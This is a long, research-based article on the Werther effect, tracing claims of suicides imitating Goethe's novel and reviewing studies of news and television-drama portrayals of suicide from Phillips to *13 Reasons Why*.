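# Imitation of fictional conduct and the Werther effect

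## Goethe's Werther and the meanings of imitation

Anyone who is struggling, or who is worried about someone else, can get help now from a crisis line or an emergency service.

The Werther effect is a rise in suicides or suicide attempts after the media report or portray a suicide. The American sociologist David Phillips coined the term in 1974, taking it from Johann Wolfgang von Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*. Its unhappy hero ends his own life, and according to a story told almost ever since, young readers across Europe did the same. Suicide researchers now use the term mostly for rises that follow news reports, but the old story is about fiction. Critics have since asked whether people also imitate invented characters in television drama and in violent novels and films. Researchers have lately begun to ask something similar about language models, the programs behind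 AI assistants, which learn from huge collections of text that include a lot of fiction.

The worry that people will imitate fiction is older than Goethe's book. In 1723 the Japanese authorities banned Kabuki plays in which two lovers die together, after reports that couples were acting out the plots.

### The novel and its readers

Karl Wilhelm Jerusalem, a twenty-five-year-old lawyer and legation secretary in Wetzlar, died by suicide at the end of October 1772. The local nobility looked down on him, he clashed with his superiors, and he loved a woman who was engaged to someone else. He had also written about suicide as a philosophical question. Goethe knew him slightly and had spent that summer in Wetzlar, in love with Charlotte Buff, the fiancée of his friend Johann Christian Kestner. Early in 1774 he combined the two stories in a short novel made up mostly of Werther's letters, which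 he finished in five and a half weeks.

*Werther* went on sale at the Leipzig book fair in September 1774. Sauerland (2010), in *Wertherfieber*, counts about thirty editions of the first version by 1790 and about twenty-five of Goethe's 1787 revision. The novel was translated into French in 1775, English in 1779 and Italian in 1781. Readers wrote to one another about their tears. August Wilhelm Rehberg, later a Hanoverian official, recalled weeping for four weeks at seventeen because he could never be such a man as Werther. Johann Georg Zimmermann, a royal physician of forty-six, needed a fortnight's rest after the first volume before he dared to open the second. Young men wore Werther's blue coat, yellow waistcoat and boots and left their hair unpowdered, and manufacturers sold Werther prints and porcelain. Admirers from every class visited Jerusalem's grave on fixed days and sang there.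 When workmen filled in the grave in 1779, an innkeeper in a nearby village raised a mound in his garden, put an urn on top and claimed it was the real grave.

According to Sauerland, most reviewers disliked the book, and the clergy thought it dangerous. Johann Melchior Goeze, a Hamburg pastor, warned in April 1775 that it taught excitable young people to think of suicide as a kind of freedom. The theological faculty at Leipzig had obtained a ban at the start of that year, but officials enforced it laxly and the publisher kept printing for some time. The authorities in Copenhagen also banned the novel. Thorson (1998), in *Självmordsepidemi efter ”den unge Werther”?*, relates that a parish priest in Milan bought up every copy he could find to protect his parishioners.

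Other writers tried to correct the story. Gotthold Ephraim Lessing, the leading German dramatist of the day, wrote to a friend within a month of publication that the ending needed rewriting. He also resented the portrait of Jerusalem, whom he had known as a serious thinker and whose essays he later edited. Friedrich Nicolai, a Berlin publisher, supplied a new ending in 1775. The Public Domain Review's *The Joys of Young Werther (1775)* describes how his parody begins with a conversation between Hans, a youth intoxicated by the novel, and Martin, a sensible older man. Nicolai then retells the story so that Albert, Lotte's husband-to-be, ensures that Werther survives and gives up Lotte to him. The couple quarrel, recover, save money and grow cabbages. In a 1776 play called *The Werther Fever*, the hero's father sends him to America. Johann August Schlettwein, an economist, had Werther speak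 from the next world to express regret and tell others not to follow him.

All these authors assumed that readers copy the hero's conduct, so that a better hero would make better readers. They also simplified the book, which made its hero easier to cure. Goethe's Werther despairs of his whole situation, including the snubs of the aristocracy and the narrow range of work open to him, while the parodies, as Sauerland points out, leave only the unhappy love affair.

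Goethe answered Nicolai with an obscene poem and, in 1791, with a mock prayer for deliverance from Werther's sorrows and still more from his joys. He made the 1787 version somewhat less inviting to readers who saw themselves in the hero. In his autobiography, in 1814, he wrote that his friends had thought they must turn poetry into reality and act out the novel, and that what began with a few spread to the general public. Later authors often quote this as a confession that the book killed people, but Goethe was looking back forty years and gave no names or numbers. The usual quotation also leaves out the end of the sentence. In the fuller text that Sauerland prints, Goethe goes on to complain that a little book which had done him so much good was decried as extremely harmful. In old age he told his secretary Eckermann that the "Werther period" was not a stage in the history of culture, and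 that everyone passes through a time when the book seems written for him alone.

### The deaths attributed to the book

No reliable count of suicides exists for the German states of the 1770s, so nobody can test statistically for a rise. The surviving evidence consists of scattered individual cases in letters, memoirs and newspapers. A search of digitised newspapers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, reaching back to 1774, returned 7,473 articles, but only twelve described a particular death that the press had connected with the novel. The table below lists the cases with a recognisable link to the novel, from that search and from older literature.

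| Year | Who died | What ties the death to the novel |
|---|---|---|
| 1777 | A boy of seventeen in northern Germany | A copy on his table; a farewell letter that alluded to Werther |
| 1778 | Christel von Laßberg, of Weimar | A copy that she had with her |
| 1780 | A young man | A farewell letter that mentioned "his Lotte" |
| Undated | A youth | A copy that he had with him |
| Undated | A young man of eighteen | His mother's statement that he had marked passages in the book |
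| 1835 | A German woman living in Paris | A copy by her bed |
| 1845 | A man | A copy in his pocket |
| 1873 | A student in Germany | A farewell letter that named the novel |
| 1873 | A young man in Germany, some weeks later | A copy beside him |
| 1876 | An actress | An open copy beside her |
| 1880 | A couple in Austria | An open copy beside them |
| 1903 | A woman in Paris | She had been watching a stage version |

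The two undated cases come from Johann Wilhelm Appell, who wrote a history of Werther and his age in the mid-nineteenth century. Goethe mentioned Laßberg's death in his diaries. All the other entries are based on newspapers published soon after the event.

Most of the evidence linking particular suicides to the novel is weak. Pessimists Archive's *The 1774 Novel Blamed for Youth Suicide*, from a newsletter that collects old alarms about new media, counts nineteen deaths that earlier authors had attributed to the book. In ten of them the only evidence was that the dead person owned a copy, and only two had a direct tie to the book. Dozens of editions were in circulation, so one would expect many young people to own a copy whether or not it had influenced them. Jerusalem left a copy of Lessing's tragedy *Emilia Galotti* on his table, a detail that Goethe carried over into the novel, but nobody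 has proposed that the play led to suicides. The farewell letters are better evidence because they show that the person had Werther's story in mind, though they do not establish whether he would have lived without it.

If the novel had set off a wave of deaths, the cases should cluster in the years when the craze was at its height. Three of the dated cases fall within six years of publication, and the rest fall between 1835 and 1903. Part of that pattern arises because archives hold far more newspapers from the later nineteenth century than from the eighteenth.

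Newspapers may also have left cases unreported. When the *Reichspostreuter*, a north German newspaper, reported the death of 1777, its editors claimed to know of further cases and said that they were withholding them to spare the families. Relatives had reason to conceal a suicide, since churches condemned it as a sin and it remained a crime into the nineteenth century. But a witness named Heidecke wrote in his 1783 description of Leipzig that everyone had expected large numbers of young people to die every year, and that so far not one had died for his Lotte. If the reports of 1777 and 1780 are right, his claim is wrong for Germany as a whole. Still, he lived in the town that had banned the book, and his impression is hard to reconcile with an epidemic.

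People expected readers to imitate Werther's suicide before there was any documented case. In November 1774, some weeks after publication, the editors of the *Reichspostreuter* wished that Goethe had never written the novel and feared what might follow. From then on, newspaper readers knew that a copy found beside a body was supposed to be a sign of imitation.

The claims grew over time. In 1898 an Austrian journalist wrote of the "thousands" whom *Werther* had led to their deaths, and in 1915 another repeated a saying that the book had caused more suicides than it contained letters. An essay of 1922 listed five victims, one of them a young woman in Munich whose case the literary scholar Norbert Bachleitner has since discredited. Details have changed too. Thorson dates Laßberg's death to 16 January 1778 and puts the book in her bag; Pessimists Archive puts it in her coat pocket, and at least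 one modern account dates the death to 1788. Thorson's parish priest in Milan becomes a bishop with a staff in an article in The New World. Pessimists Archive quotes a remark of 1813 that the novel had caused more suicides than the most beautiful woman in the world. In Thorson's version, Madame de Staël claims that it caused several suicides *among* the world's beautiful women. Both versions surely come from the same sentence, with beautiful women changed from a cause of suicide to its victims.

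Modern scholars have repeated the claim too. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021), a review of 108 papers, opens by stating that numerous suicides across Europe followed the novel. The introduction to *Anomie or Imitation?*, a study of celebrity suicides in 34 countries, says that the fictional death induced "an increase in real suicides at the time". The Public Domain Review places numerous deaths in the first few weeks after publication, but the newspaper search found none from that period.

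Those who have gone back to the sources are more doubtful that the novel caused an epidemic of suicides. Thorson, a Swedish physician and injury researcher, concluded in 1998 that the feared epidemic had apparently not happened. In 2003 he and P.-A. Öberg found a few cases of imitation but judged the evidence for an epidemic unconvincing, adding that the answer depends a good deal on how one defines an epidemic. Thorson had jokingly illustrated this problem in 1998 by quoting a Stockholm medical officer for whom one case was no case, two were one too many and three were an epidemic. Rüdiger Safranski, one of Goethe's biographers, dismisses the epidemic as a persistent rumour. The psychologist David Lester replied to Thorson and Öberg that another book may be a better example. In *A Possible Suicide Epidemic After Weininger's "Sex and Character"*, he points to Otto Weininger's 1903 book, a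 treatise rather than a novel, and to young, educated Jewish women among its readers.

It seems likely that some readers died by suicide with Werther in mind, and that a few of them meant others to notice. No surviving evidence shows that the novel increased the number of suicides. The writer Karl Philipp Moritz saw himself as a second Werther and came close to suicide, but changed his mind, sought out Goethe and wrote his own book about his unhappy passion.

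### Phillips's newspapers

When Phillips took up the question, the prevailing view was that of the French sociologist Émile Durkheim. In *Suicide* (1897), Durkheim accepted that one suicide might influence a few people nearby, but he denied that suggestion could change a national total. He thought that those who did respond would have died before long anyway.

In *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide*, the paper that gave the Werther effect its name, Phillips compared thirty-five suicide stories that appeared on the front page of the *New York Times* between 1947 and 1967 with monthly suicide totals in the United States. All the stories reported real deaths, and he did not study novels, plays or films.

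Phillips compared the number of suicides in the month of a front-page suicide story with the average for the same month in the years before and after. For example, one story ran at the beginning of November 1965, and 1,710 people in the United States died by suicide that month. The number was 1,639 in November 1964 and 1,665 in November 1966, an average of 1,652, so there were 58 more deaths than expected if the story made no difference. Comparing the same month in each year controls for the season, and using one year before and one after controls for any steady trend. If another front-page suicide fell in a comparison month, Phillips used the next year along. If a story ran after the 23rd, he looked at the following month, on the assumption that any influence lasts about two weeks. Moving the cut-off to the 15th did not change the result.

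The total was higher than expected after 26 stories or pairs of stories and lower after 7. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 26 rises would occur fewer than seven times in ten thousand. Over the month of each story and the month after it, there were 2,034 more deaths than expected in all, or about 58 per story. The national total was usually about 1,500 a month, so this was a rise of roughly 2%.

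A rise in suicides after a story does not show that the story caused it, so Phillips looked for patterns that would be hard to explain otherwise. He found no excess in the month before the story. When a story ran in the first half of a month, 98% of the excess fell in that same month; when it ran later, only 47% did, and the rest fell in the next month. Stories that also reached the front page of the *New York Daily News* preceded larger rises, and the rise grew with the number of days they stayed there, from about 25 extra deaths for none to about 198 for four. But the four-day group contains only one story, about a film star, and the two-day and three-day groups contain two each, so this trend is weaker evidence than it appears. The comparison across countries is stronger. When a story made the front page in New York but not in the London *Daily Mirror*, suicides rose more in the United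 States than in England and Wales. The two stories that did lead the *Mirror* preceded an average rise of 13.5% in England and Wales, though this is again a very small sample.

He also tested other explanations. If grief for a public figure caused the rise, suicides should also have risen after the deaths of presidents, but they rose after five such deaths and fell after three, about what chance would produce. If coroners who had read the papers were just quicker to rule a doubtful death a suicide, recorded accidents and homicides should have fallen to match, and he reported no sign of this.

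The economy was harder to rule out. *Imitation and Suicide* (1984), a re-examination in the same journal, extended the data to 1977 and again found that suicides tended to rise after stories about prominent people. However, it raised the possibility that both prominent people and the general public die by suicide more often in years when business is bad. Phillips's method of comparing a year with its two neighbours removes a steady trend, but if the middle year is a slump and the outer two are not, the expected number of suicides comes out too low. The timing within the month counts against this objection, since there is no reason to expect a recession to begin on the day a story reaches the front page.

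Later studies of news reports have mostly supported Phillips's findings. *The Impact of a Widely Publicized Celebrity Suicide* (2022) cites a pooled estimate that suicides rise by between 8 and 18% after a celebrity's suicide. *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* reports that the media effect is smaller than that of other psychological and social risk factors.

Two terms recur in this research. A rate ratio is the observed rate divided by the expected rate, so 1.18 means the rate was 18% higher than expected. Phillips's figures for November 1965 give a ratio of about 1.04. An ecological study compares totals for a whole population, without data on which individuals saw the story.

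The main weakness of Phillips's study is that it is ecological, so nobody knows whether any of the 2,034 had read the newspaper in question. The usual alternative, as *A Longitudinal Dynamic perspective on quality in journalism* (2023) sets out, is to survey individuals and see whether those who saw more coverage report more suicidal thoughts. The problem with that approach is that people in distress may seek such coverage out. Experiments would settle more, but there are hardly any, for ethical reasons.

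### Four meanings of imitation

Marsden (2000) complained in *The Werther Effect*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sussex, that the field had no theory to guide research and interpret data, in addition to its problems of method. One sign of this is that "imitation" covers several different processes. A person may copy someone's decision to act, their way of acting, their attitude toward the act, or the sort of person they are.

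Triggering occurs when a story prompts or hastens an act by someone already at risk. For example, a woman with long-term depression may see heavy coverage of a suicide during a bad week and attempt suicide in a crisis she might otherwise have come through. Domaradzki gives the two usual explanations. In the social learning explanation, vulnerable people pick up from the media the idea that suicide solves personal problems. In the identification explanation, they take the point of view of someone they admire, or who seems similar to them in age, sex or troubles, and feel drawn to do as that person did.

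Method transmission is narrower. A story affects how a person acts, and may or may not affect whether they act. For example, someone who already intends to act switches to the method shown in a film. Critics of the Werther effect often suspect that it is only method transmission. In Sauerland's summary, they hold that the copied manner is external and that the death would have happened without any model. Goethe's contemporaries had already made this argument.

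Norm change means that a story makes an act seem more common, acceptable or effective. Pastor Goeze feared this kind of change, in which a generation would come to see suicide as something a person of feeling might reasonably choose. He could fear this without supposing that any particular reader was in danger.

A disposition is a lasting tendency to act, feel or judge in a certain way across many situations. The educator Johann Jakob Mochel accused sentimental books of stirring up discontent with God and other people. A reader who acquired that disposition from *Werther* would be quicker to despair over a sermon or a dull job as well as a love affair, and suicide would be only one possible sign of the change, and a rare one.

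These processes would leave different traces.

| | When the change appears | Manner of acting | Who changes | Later dip in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering | Days or weeks after the story | No particular shift | People already at risk, especially those who resemble the person in the story | Yes, if the story only brings acts forward; no, if it prompts acts that would never have happened |
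| Method transmission | Soon after the story, and for as long as people remember it | A shift towards the manner shown and away from others | People who would have acted anyway | None, because the total need not rise |
| Norm change | Gradually, and more with repetition | No particular shift | A broad audience, including many who never act; it should show in their attitudes | No |
| Disposition | Slowly, and long after the story | Shows in many kinds of conduct besides suicide | Absorbed or frequent readers, whether or not they were at risk before | No |

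The meanings of imitation in these rows can combine. A change in norms could make a later story more likely to trigger someone. A change in method can increase deaths without increasing attempts, if the new method is more often fatal.

Phillips's figures bear mainly on triggering. Triggering would produce a rise in suicides that starts with the story and fades within two months, while a slow change of norms or a change of character would not. His monthly totals cannot show a shift of method, because such a shift does not change the total.

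Phillips meant to refute Durkheim by testing for a dip in suicides after each story. If the stories only hastened deaths that were coming anyway, suicides in the following months should fall below the usual number by about as much as they had exceeded it in the month of the story. He found no such shortfall and concluded that the stories do not merely move deaths forward by a month or two. He conceded that they might hasten some deaths and cause others, and that they might move deaths forward by longer. He could not rule out a longer shift because fifty-eight deaths taken evenly from the next twelve months would lower each month's total of some 1,500 by about five, too few to see against the ordinary variation from month to month.

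The cases from Werther's century do even less to distinguish the four. When an open copy lay beside the dead, the novel may have turned a crisis into a suicide, it may have supplied only the staging for a death already decided on, or it may have had no influence. The theologians most feared a lasting change of character, but counting deaths is the wrong way to detect one, and philosophers still dispute whether a story can cause it.

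## Suicide in television drama before streaming

Television dramas reached millions of viewers at a known time, whereas readers took up *Werther* over months and years, so nobody can say when the novel's influence should have begun. From the early 1970s, researchers studied fictional suicides as Phillips had studied real ones, by comparing the days or weeks after a broadcast with those before it. Some counted deaths. Others counted people treated in hospital after a suicide attempt, who are more numerous. This made small changes easier to detect but missed anyone who was not treated in hospital.

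### American soap operas

Phillips made the first large claim about American drama in 1982, when he reported in the *American Journal of Sociology* that suicide stories in daytime serials had triggered further suicides in the United States during 1977. He also reported a rise in fatal accidents of a kind that he suspected included hidden suicides. If he was right, a suicide story could prompt imitation even when it involved no celebrity and viewers knew the death was fictional.

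Kessler and Stipp (1984) re-examined the same year in the same journal and found errors in the dates. Phillips had taken his list of stories from newspaper summaries of the serials and had put eight of the thirteen on the wrong day. Such errors invalidate a before-and-after comparison. If a story airs on a Thursday but the researcher enters it under the following Monday, the days on which viewers were most likely to respond count as days before the story, and any deaths on them raise the baseline. If the researcher enters the story too early, deaths that happened before anyone had seen the episode count as its consequences.

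Kessler and Stipp corrected Phillips's dates for the stories, added several he had overlooked, and used daily death figures. They found no link between the serials and later deaths. The rise Phillips reported appeared only with the wrong dates, so the stories probably did not cause it.

*Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) reports that only two of the fifteen stories in the replication of Phillips's study ended in a death, and that the replication followed each story for just four days, including the day of broadcast. The replication therefore removes Phillips's evidence for triggering but provides little evidence about serials in which a character dies. Like Phillips's monthly totals, its counts combine all methods, so they cannot show whether viewers copied the method portrayed.

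### Four films about teenagers

Between October 1984 and February 1985 the three big American networks broadcast four films about suicide, meant largely for teenagers and their families. Young people die in three of them, *Silence of the Heart* and *Hear Me Cry* on CBS and *Surviving* on ABC. The fourth, NBC's *A Reason to Live*, is about a teenager who tries to prevent his father's suicide.

*The impact of suicide in television movies* (Gould and Shaffer, 1986) compared teenage suicides and suicide attempts in the New York area in the two weeks before and after each film. David Shaffer's research unit at Columbia University was already recording every suicide of a person under twenty in the area for a four-year study, and six local hospitals provided figures on attempts. The hospitals saw an average of 14 teenage attempts in the two weeks before a film and 22 in the two weeks after. Suicides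 exceeded the predicted number after three of the films. The researchers considered whether the films had only made doctors and medical examiners more alert, or had prompted teenagers who would otherwise have gone untreated to go to hospital, and thought both unlikely.

According to *Studies Link Rise in Teen Suicides to TV Programs* in the Los Angeles Times, network spokesmen immediately objected that Gould and Shaffer had counted only harm and left out the teenagers who called a crisis line because of a film. CBS pointed to *Silence of the Heart*, the only film after which the researchers recorded no suicides. The network had aired programmes about prevention alongside it and had worked with crisis lines and treatment centres.

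That one film is weak evidence either way. The United States then had about 1,700 suicides a year among people aged fifteen to nineteen, or about 65 a fortnight. New York's share would be a handful, so a fortnight with none could easily occur by chance. The rises that followed other films are weak evidence for the same reason, since two or three deaths either way decide the result. The pattern is also odd if teenagers were copying the characters, because no deaths followed a film in which a boy dies, while an excess followed the film about a son trying to prevent a death.

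Two of the four films aired so close together that the weeks after one overlapped with the weeks before the next, so Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues could use only two of the films when they reanalysed the suicide attempts.

Ostroff and colleagues, American psychiatrists whose work Domaradzki summarises, saw more young people after suicide attempts once *Surviving* had aired, and everyone they interviewed had seen it. This is closer to individual evidence than the New York figures. It would be stronger with a comparison group, because if most local teenagers had watched the film, nearly everyone interviewed would have seen it whether or not it had any effect.

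Phillips had argued that newspapers, and later soap operas, affected suicides, but he now argued that films did not. He and D. J. Paight applied the New York design to California and Pennsylvania, leaving out *Silence of the Heart*, and found slightly fewer teenage suicides after the other three films than before them. There was still no rise when they added the New York deaths. They called it premature to worry about fatal effects of televised fiction. Shaffer replied that his team had since studied three more cities, and he, Gould and a colleague published that work in 1988. The results differ between areas.

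| Area | Researchers | Suicides after the films |
|---|---|---|
| New York area | Gould and Shaffer | More than predicted after three of four films |
| Cleveland | Gould, Shaffer and a colleague | A rise like New York's |
| Los Angeles | Gould, Shaffer and a colleague | No change |
| Dallas | Gould, Shaffer and a colleague | No change |
| California and Pennsylvania | Phillips and Paight | Slightly fewer |

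The Los Angeles figures are not independent of those for California, so they add little to Phillips and Paight's result.

Shaffer denied that there was any contradiction. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Link Between TV Movies, Youth Suicide Disputed*, 1987) that the New York study had included attempts, which are far more common than deaths and which Phillips had not counted. He also thought that the films might have worked differently from place to place, since the number of local stations carrying them, the amount of related programming and the seminars held in schools all varied. This is plausible, but nobody had measured those differences before the results came in, and it is unclear whether they would have strengthened or weakened the films' effect. CBS credited the material around *Silence of the Heart* with protecting viewers, but Shaffer had reason to doubt that such material always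 helps. *Studies Shed New Light on Teen-Age Suicides* (Viadero, 1987) describes Shaffer's study of eleven New Jersey high schools, six of which had a suicide-prevention programme. Attitudes hardly changed in a month, and some of the few students who had already had suicidal thoughts said that the classes might have made their problems harder to handle, but most students said they were now more likely to use a crisis line.

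Phillips had a different explanation for the gap between films and news. A big news story runs on several channels and in the papers for days, while a film is shown once. "If you see one ad on television, it doesn't do anything at all," he told Viadero. In the same journal issue as the New York study, he and Lundie Carstensen had reported that teenage suicides rose by nearly 7% in the week after network news stories about suicide. Repetition may well matter, but this explanation is hard to reconcile with his own 1982 paper, which found an effect after a single episode of a serial.

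Chance is the other possible explanation, and perhaps the best one. California and Pennsylvania had about a sixth of the American population, so roughly thirty suicides would be expected at these ages in three fortnights. A 50% rise, about what people took from the New York study, would have added fifteen deaths, and Phillips and Paight would probably have noticed. A 10% rise would have added three, which they could not have distinguished from ordinary variation. The results from the two states are therefore evidence against a large national effect, but they don't rule out a small one.

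*Fictional depiction of suicide in television films and imitation effects* (Berman, 1988) used a national sample of suicides, which avoids the problem of choosing cities. It covered three films, including two from the New York study, *A Reason to Live* and *Surviving*. Suicides did not increase after the broadcasts. After one film, the method it had shown became significantly more common (p < 0.05), but with three films tested, one such result could be due to chance. Taken at face value, Berman's finding is that a film influenced the method of suicide without causing additional suicides. The New York figures, if they are not due to chance, suggest that films can trigger suicides, since both attempts and deaths rose within a fortnight. Berman thought that any effect depended on a complicated mixture of the film, the viewer, the time and the place.

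### *Tod eines Schülers*

In January and February 1981 the West German channel ZDF showed *Tod eines Schülers* ("Death of a Schoolboy"), a six-part drama about the suicide of Claus Wagner, a nineteen-year-old student. Each episode opens with his death, and the series goes back over his life from the points of view of his parents, teachers, classmates and girlfriend, and finally his own. It won a major German television award, and parents' associations attacked it, fearing that young viewers would copy Claus. ZDF showed the series again about eighteen months later.

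The repeat gave Armin Schmidtke and Heinz Häfner, of the Central Institute of Mental Health in Mannheim, something close to an experiment. In a 1988 paper, they used national suicide figures from 1976 to 1984 to compare the roughly ten weeks after each broadcast began with the same weeks in the other years, focusing on deaths by the method shown in the series. Among people aged fifteen to nineteen, these deaths rose by up to 175% after the first broadcast and by 115% after the second.

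The second broadcast sets this study apart from the American ones. A cold winter, a bad year for school-leavers or a change in how officials recorded deaths might coincide with one broadcast, but to explain both rises it would have to end after the first and recur with the second. The increase was also clearest among those closest to Claus in age and sex, as one would expect if viewers identified with him. There is no particular reason why a general worsening of young people's mental health would show up in deaths by this one method, at these ages, in these two periods.

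The evidence still has weak points. Few people of that age die by any one method in ten weeks, so a huge percentage can reflect a small number of deaths. Schmidtke and Häfner did not adjust for longer trends. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues put the study in the same low category as most of the older work, though it is the only older study of deaths in which they found an association. ZDF commissioned two further studies, which concluded that nobody could establish a link between the series and teenage suicides. ZDF had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also kept the series off the home-video market until 2009.

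The main figures cover only one method, so on their own they could mean that the series influenced the choice of method without causing additional suicides. In Domaradzki's summary, Schmidtke and Häfner found that suicides rose overall as well as by the method shown, which would mean that the series also triggered deaths. The figures for the single method are more secure. On balance, it is very likely that the series influenced the method some young people used, and fairly likely that it also increased the number of suicides.

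Phillips's idea about repetition fits the German case better than the soap operas he studied. Viewers of *Tod eines Schülers* saw the same death at the start of six episodes over five weeks, and saw it again when the series was re-aired. None of the American films repeated a death in this way.

### British drama

The earliest British studies examined *The Befrienders*, a BBC series about the Samaritans, volunteers who try to prevent suicide by listening to people in despair. Its eleven episodes were broadcast over ten weeks in 1972. One ends in a suicide and several include attempts. T. Holding compared suicides in Edinburgh around the broadcasts with the record since 1969, and in a separate paper did the same for people treated by a hospital unit in the city after attempts. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues recalculated his figures and found no association with suicides, but somewhat more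 attempts than expected, as in every study of attempts they pooled. The series is a poor test of either triggering or method transmission because it mixes rescues with a death, so one episode might offset the effect of another, and because one city over a few weeks gives small numbers.

*EastEnders*, the BBC's most popular serial, caused much more alarm. On 27 February 1986 Angie, one of its main characters, attempted suicide. Within weeks doctors were writing to the *Lancet*. Simon Ellis and Susan Walsh reported that Hackney Hospital, in the part of London where the serial is set, had treated 22 people for self-harm of the same broad kind in the week after the episode, compared with an average of 7 a week over the previous ten weeks. The hospital had to cancel routine admissions. A hospital in Nottingham treated 43 people, compared with its usual 23.

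Chance alone would seldom produce figures like these in a single hospital. But doctors write to journals about unusual weeks rather than ordinary ones, so we cannot learn from their letters what happened in the rest of the country. Platt (1987) collected the cases that 63 hospitals throughout Britain had treated in the week before the episode and the week after it, and in the same two weeks of 1985. After he used the 1985 figures to adjust for the season, as Phillips had done with his comparison years, the remaining increase was not statistically significant. A rise of 31% in one age group was significant, but Platt did not think it reliable, and a researcher who divides patients into enough groups will usually find a significant rise in one of them. He concluded that his figures did not support the claim of a strong imitation effect.

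Platt's survey shows how a few busy casualty departments could create the impression of a national wave, though it does not prove that the Hackney doctors were wrong about Hackney. Newspaper readers of the 1770s faced the same difficulty because they saw only the cases that somebody had thought worth reporting.

Researchers also studied two broadcasts of an episode of *Casualty*, a BBC hospital drama. The episode, first shown in January 1993 and repeated that July, featured a teenage girl who nearly dies after a suicide attempt. *Media Influence on Parasuicide*, by Simkin, Hawton and colleagues, used Oxford's existing register of attempts to follow the three weeks after a broadcast. (Parasuicide is an older British term for suicidal acts that do not end in death.) As with *Tod eines Schülers*, there was a repeat to study, but the data covered only one city's patients. A few years later, the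 same group reviewed recent British work and described its results as either negative or equivocal.

Hawton, Simkin and colleagues (1999) then carried out a larger study. They learned in advance that an episode on 2 November 1996 would show another suicide attempt, and recruited hospitals across the United Kingdom before it aired. The character was an air force pilot in his thirties whose troubles included guilt over a colleague's death, heavy drinking and a strained marriage. The nurses and doctors in the story stress how dangerous his act was, and the episode ends with him gravely ill and his survival uncertain. O'Connor, Deeks and colleagues (1999), who surveyed what viewers had learned about those dangers, put the audience at 12.8 million.

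Forty-nine hospitals reported every patient who had harmed themselves in the same broad way as the pilot, with 2,127 in the three weeks before the episode and 2,276 in the three weeks after. The rate was 17% above the baseline in the first week after the broadcast (95% confidence interval 7% to 28%) and 9% above it in the second. It was back to normal by the third week, which is consistent with the episode having triggered the increase.

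The hospitals also recorded whether patients had used the means shown in the episode. Cases involving those means rose by 19% in the first week and 23% in the second. Other cases rose less, and only among women in the first week. Patients aged twenty-five to thirty-four, the age group Hawton and colleagues matched to the pilot, showed the sharpest change. The means in the episode became more common among them and other means less common, a sign of method transmission.

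Hawton and colleagues asked the patients themselves, which almost no earlier researchers had done. Staff at 25 hospitals completed questionnaires on 1,047 people, about 55% of those who came. Of the patients who arrived in the first week, 32 had seen the episode. A fifth of these, about six people, said it had influenced their decision, and 17% said it had influenced the means they chose. Over the whole three weeks, 15% of the patients who had seen the episode reported each kind of influence. One patient remembered the pilot dying, which the episode had not shown, and had kept the story in mind for the next time of trouble. But some said the episode had put them off the means it showed because it had stressed the damage to the body. One in ten of those who had seen it said it had affected how quickly they sought help.

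Statements like these are useful, but people are poor judges of what influenced them, and an interviewer who asks about a programme may suggest it as a reason. A better test is whether viewers were over-represented among the patients, and they were not. In the three weeks before the broadcast, about 16% of patients had seen the previous week's episode. In the week after it, 18% had seen the broadcast episode, a difference well within chance. Among the general public, 22% had seen it.

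These figures cast doubt on the interpretation that the episode triggered the rise. For every 100 patients in an ordinary week, about 16 were viewers. In the week after the episode there were 117 patients for every 100 before, and 18% of them, or 21, were viewers. So only about 5 of the 17 additional patients had watched. Some of the other 12 may have heard about the story from friends or forgotten that they saw it, or the half of patients with questionnaires may have differed from the rest. Otherwise, something other than the episode must have caused most of the rise.

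The evidence for a change in means is stronger. Among viewers, the number who had used the means in the episode doubled compared with the weeks before (up 106%, interval 28% to 232%), while it changed little among non-viewers. A coincidence of timing would not produce that difference. This is the best evidence from these decades that a television drama affected what individual viewers did, and it mainly supports method transmission. Hawton and colleagues also found no sign that the episode had drawn in people with no history of self-harm, so if it did trigger some acts, they were probably among people already at risk.

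The researchers checked several other explanations. Viewers did not come to hospital any sooner than other patients, so the episode had probably not just brought in people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Press and television had paid no special attention to the subject in the days around the broadcast. Another serial, *Brookside*, showed an attempt six days later, but to an audience about a third of the size. The study lacks a control year like Platt's. Its baseline was only three weeks in October, and without figures for the same weeks of 1995 one cannot know whether early November is usually busier. Doctors including Veysey and Kamanyire wrote to question the design and conclusions, and the original team replied with further evidence. Even so, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues rate it above every other pre-streaming study of television fiction that they included.

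Hawton's group also counted deaths in England and Wales by the means shown, including suicides, accidents and undetermined cases. There were 34 in the three weeks before the broadcast and 26 in a three-week period starting a week after it. Deaths did not rise, but this is little reassurance because the numbers are small. Hospital cases rose by 7% over the full three weeks, and the same rise in deaths would have meant only two or three more.

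## The dispute over 13 Reasons Why

Netflix released all thirteen episodes of the first season of *13 Reasons Why*, adapted from a 2007 novel by Jay Asher, on 31 March 2017. Its central character, seventeen-year-old Hannah Baker, has died by suicide before the story begins. She has left recordings telling people at her school what part she thinks they played, and each episode covers one recording. Flashbacks show other students bullying and assaulting her, and the last episode originally showed her death in graphic detail. Late in the season a boy at the school also attempts suicide, which became important when researchers argued about whom the series might have affected.

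Suicide-prevention organisations objected at once. According to a meta-analysis by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, they complained that the series showed the death explicitly, presented asking for help as useless or worse, and suggested that a suicide might benefit others. *The romanticisation of mental health problems in adolescents and its implications*, a 2025 review, reports the related criticism that viewers might conclude Hannah's death achieved something, because the recordings give her a voice she lacked in life and her school begins to fight bullying in her name.

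The makers included the scene because they believed that seeing how painful and disturbing suicide is would deter viewers, according to *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020). The idea had some basis, since some of the hospital patients who had seen the 1996 episode of *Casualty* said it had deterred them. But neither the makers nor their critics had any data on this series when it came out.

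Netflix launched the series with warnings before three episodes and a website listing sources of help. More than a month later it strengthened the warnings and added one about the whole series, shown only before the first episode. Every episode of the second season, released in 2018, opened with a warning. In July 2019, more than two years after the first season's release, Netflix cut the scene of Hannah's death. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* (Guinovart, Cobo and colleagues, 2023), a review of 27 studies of the series, links the cut to public alarm and growing evidence of harm. Two studies reporting more suicides among young Americans had appeared online that spring. The controversy also led the World Health Organization to write guidelines for filmmakers.

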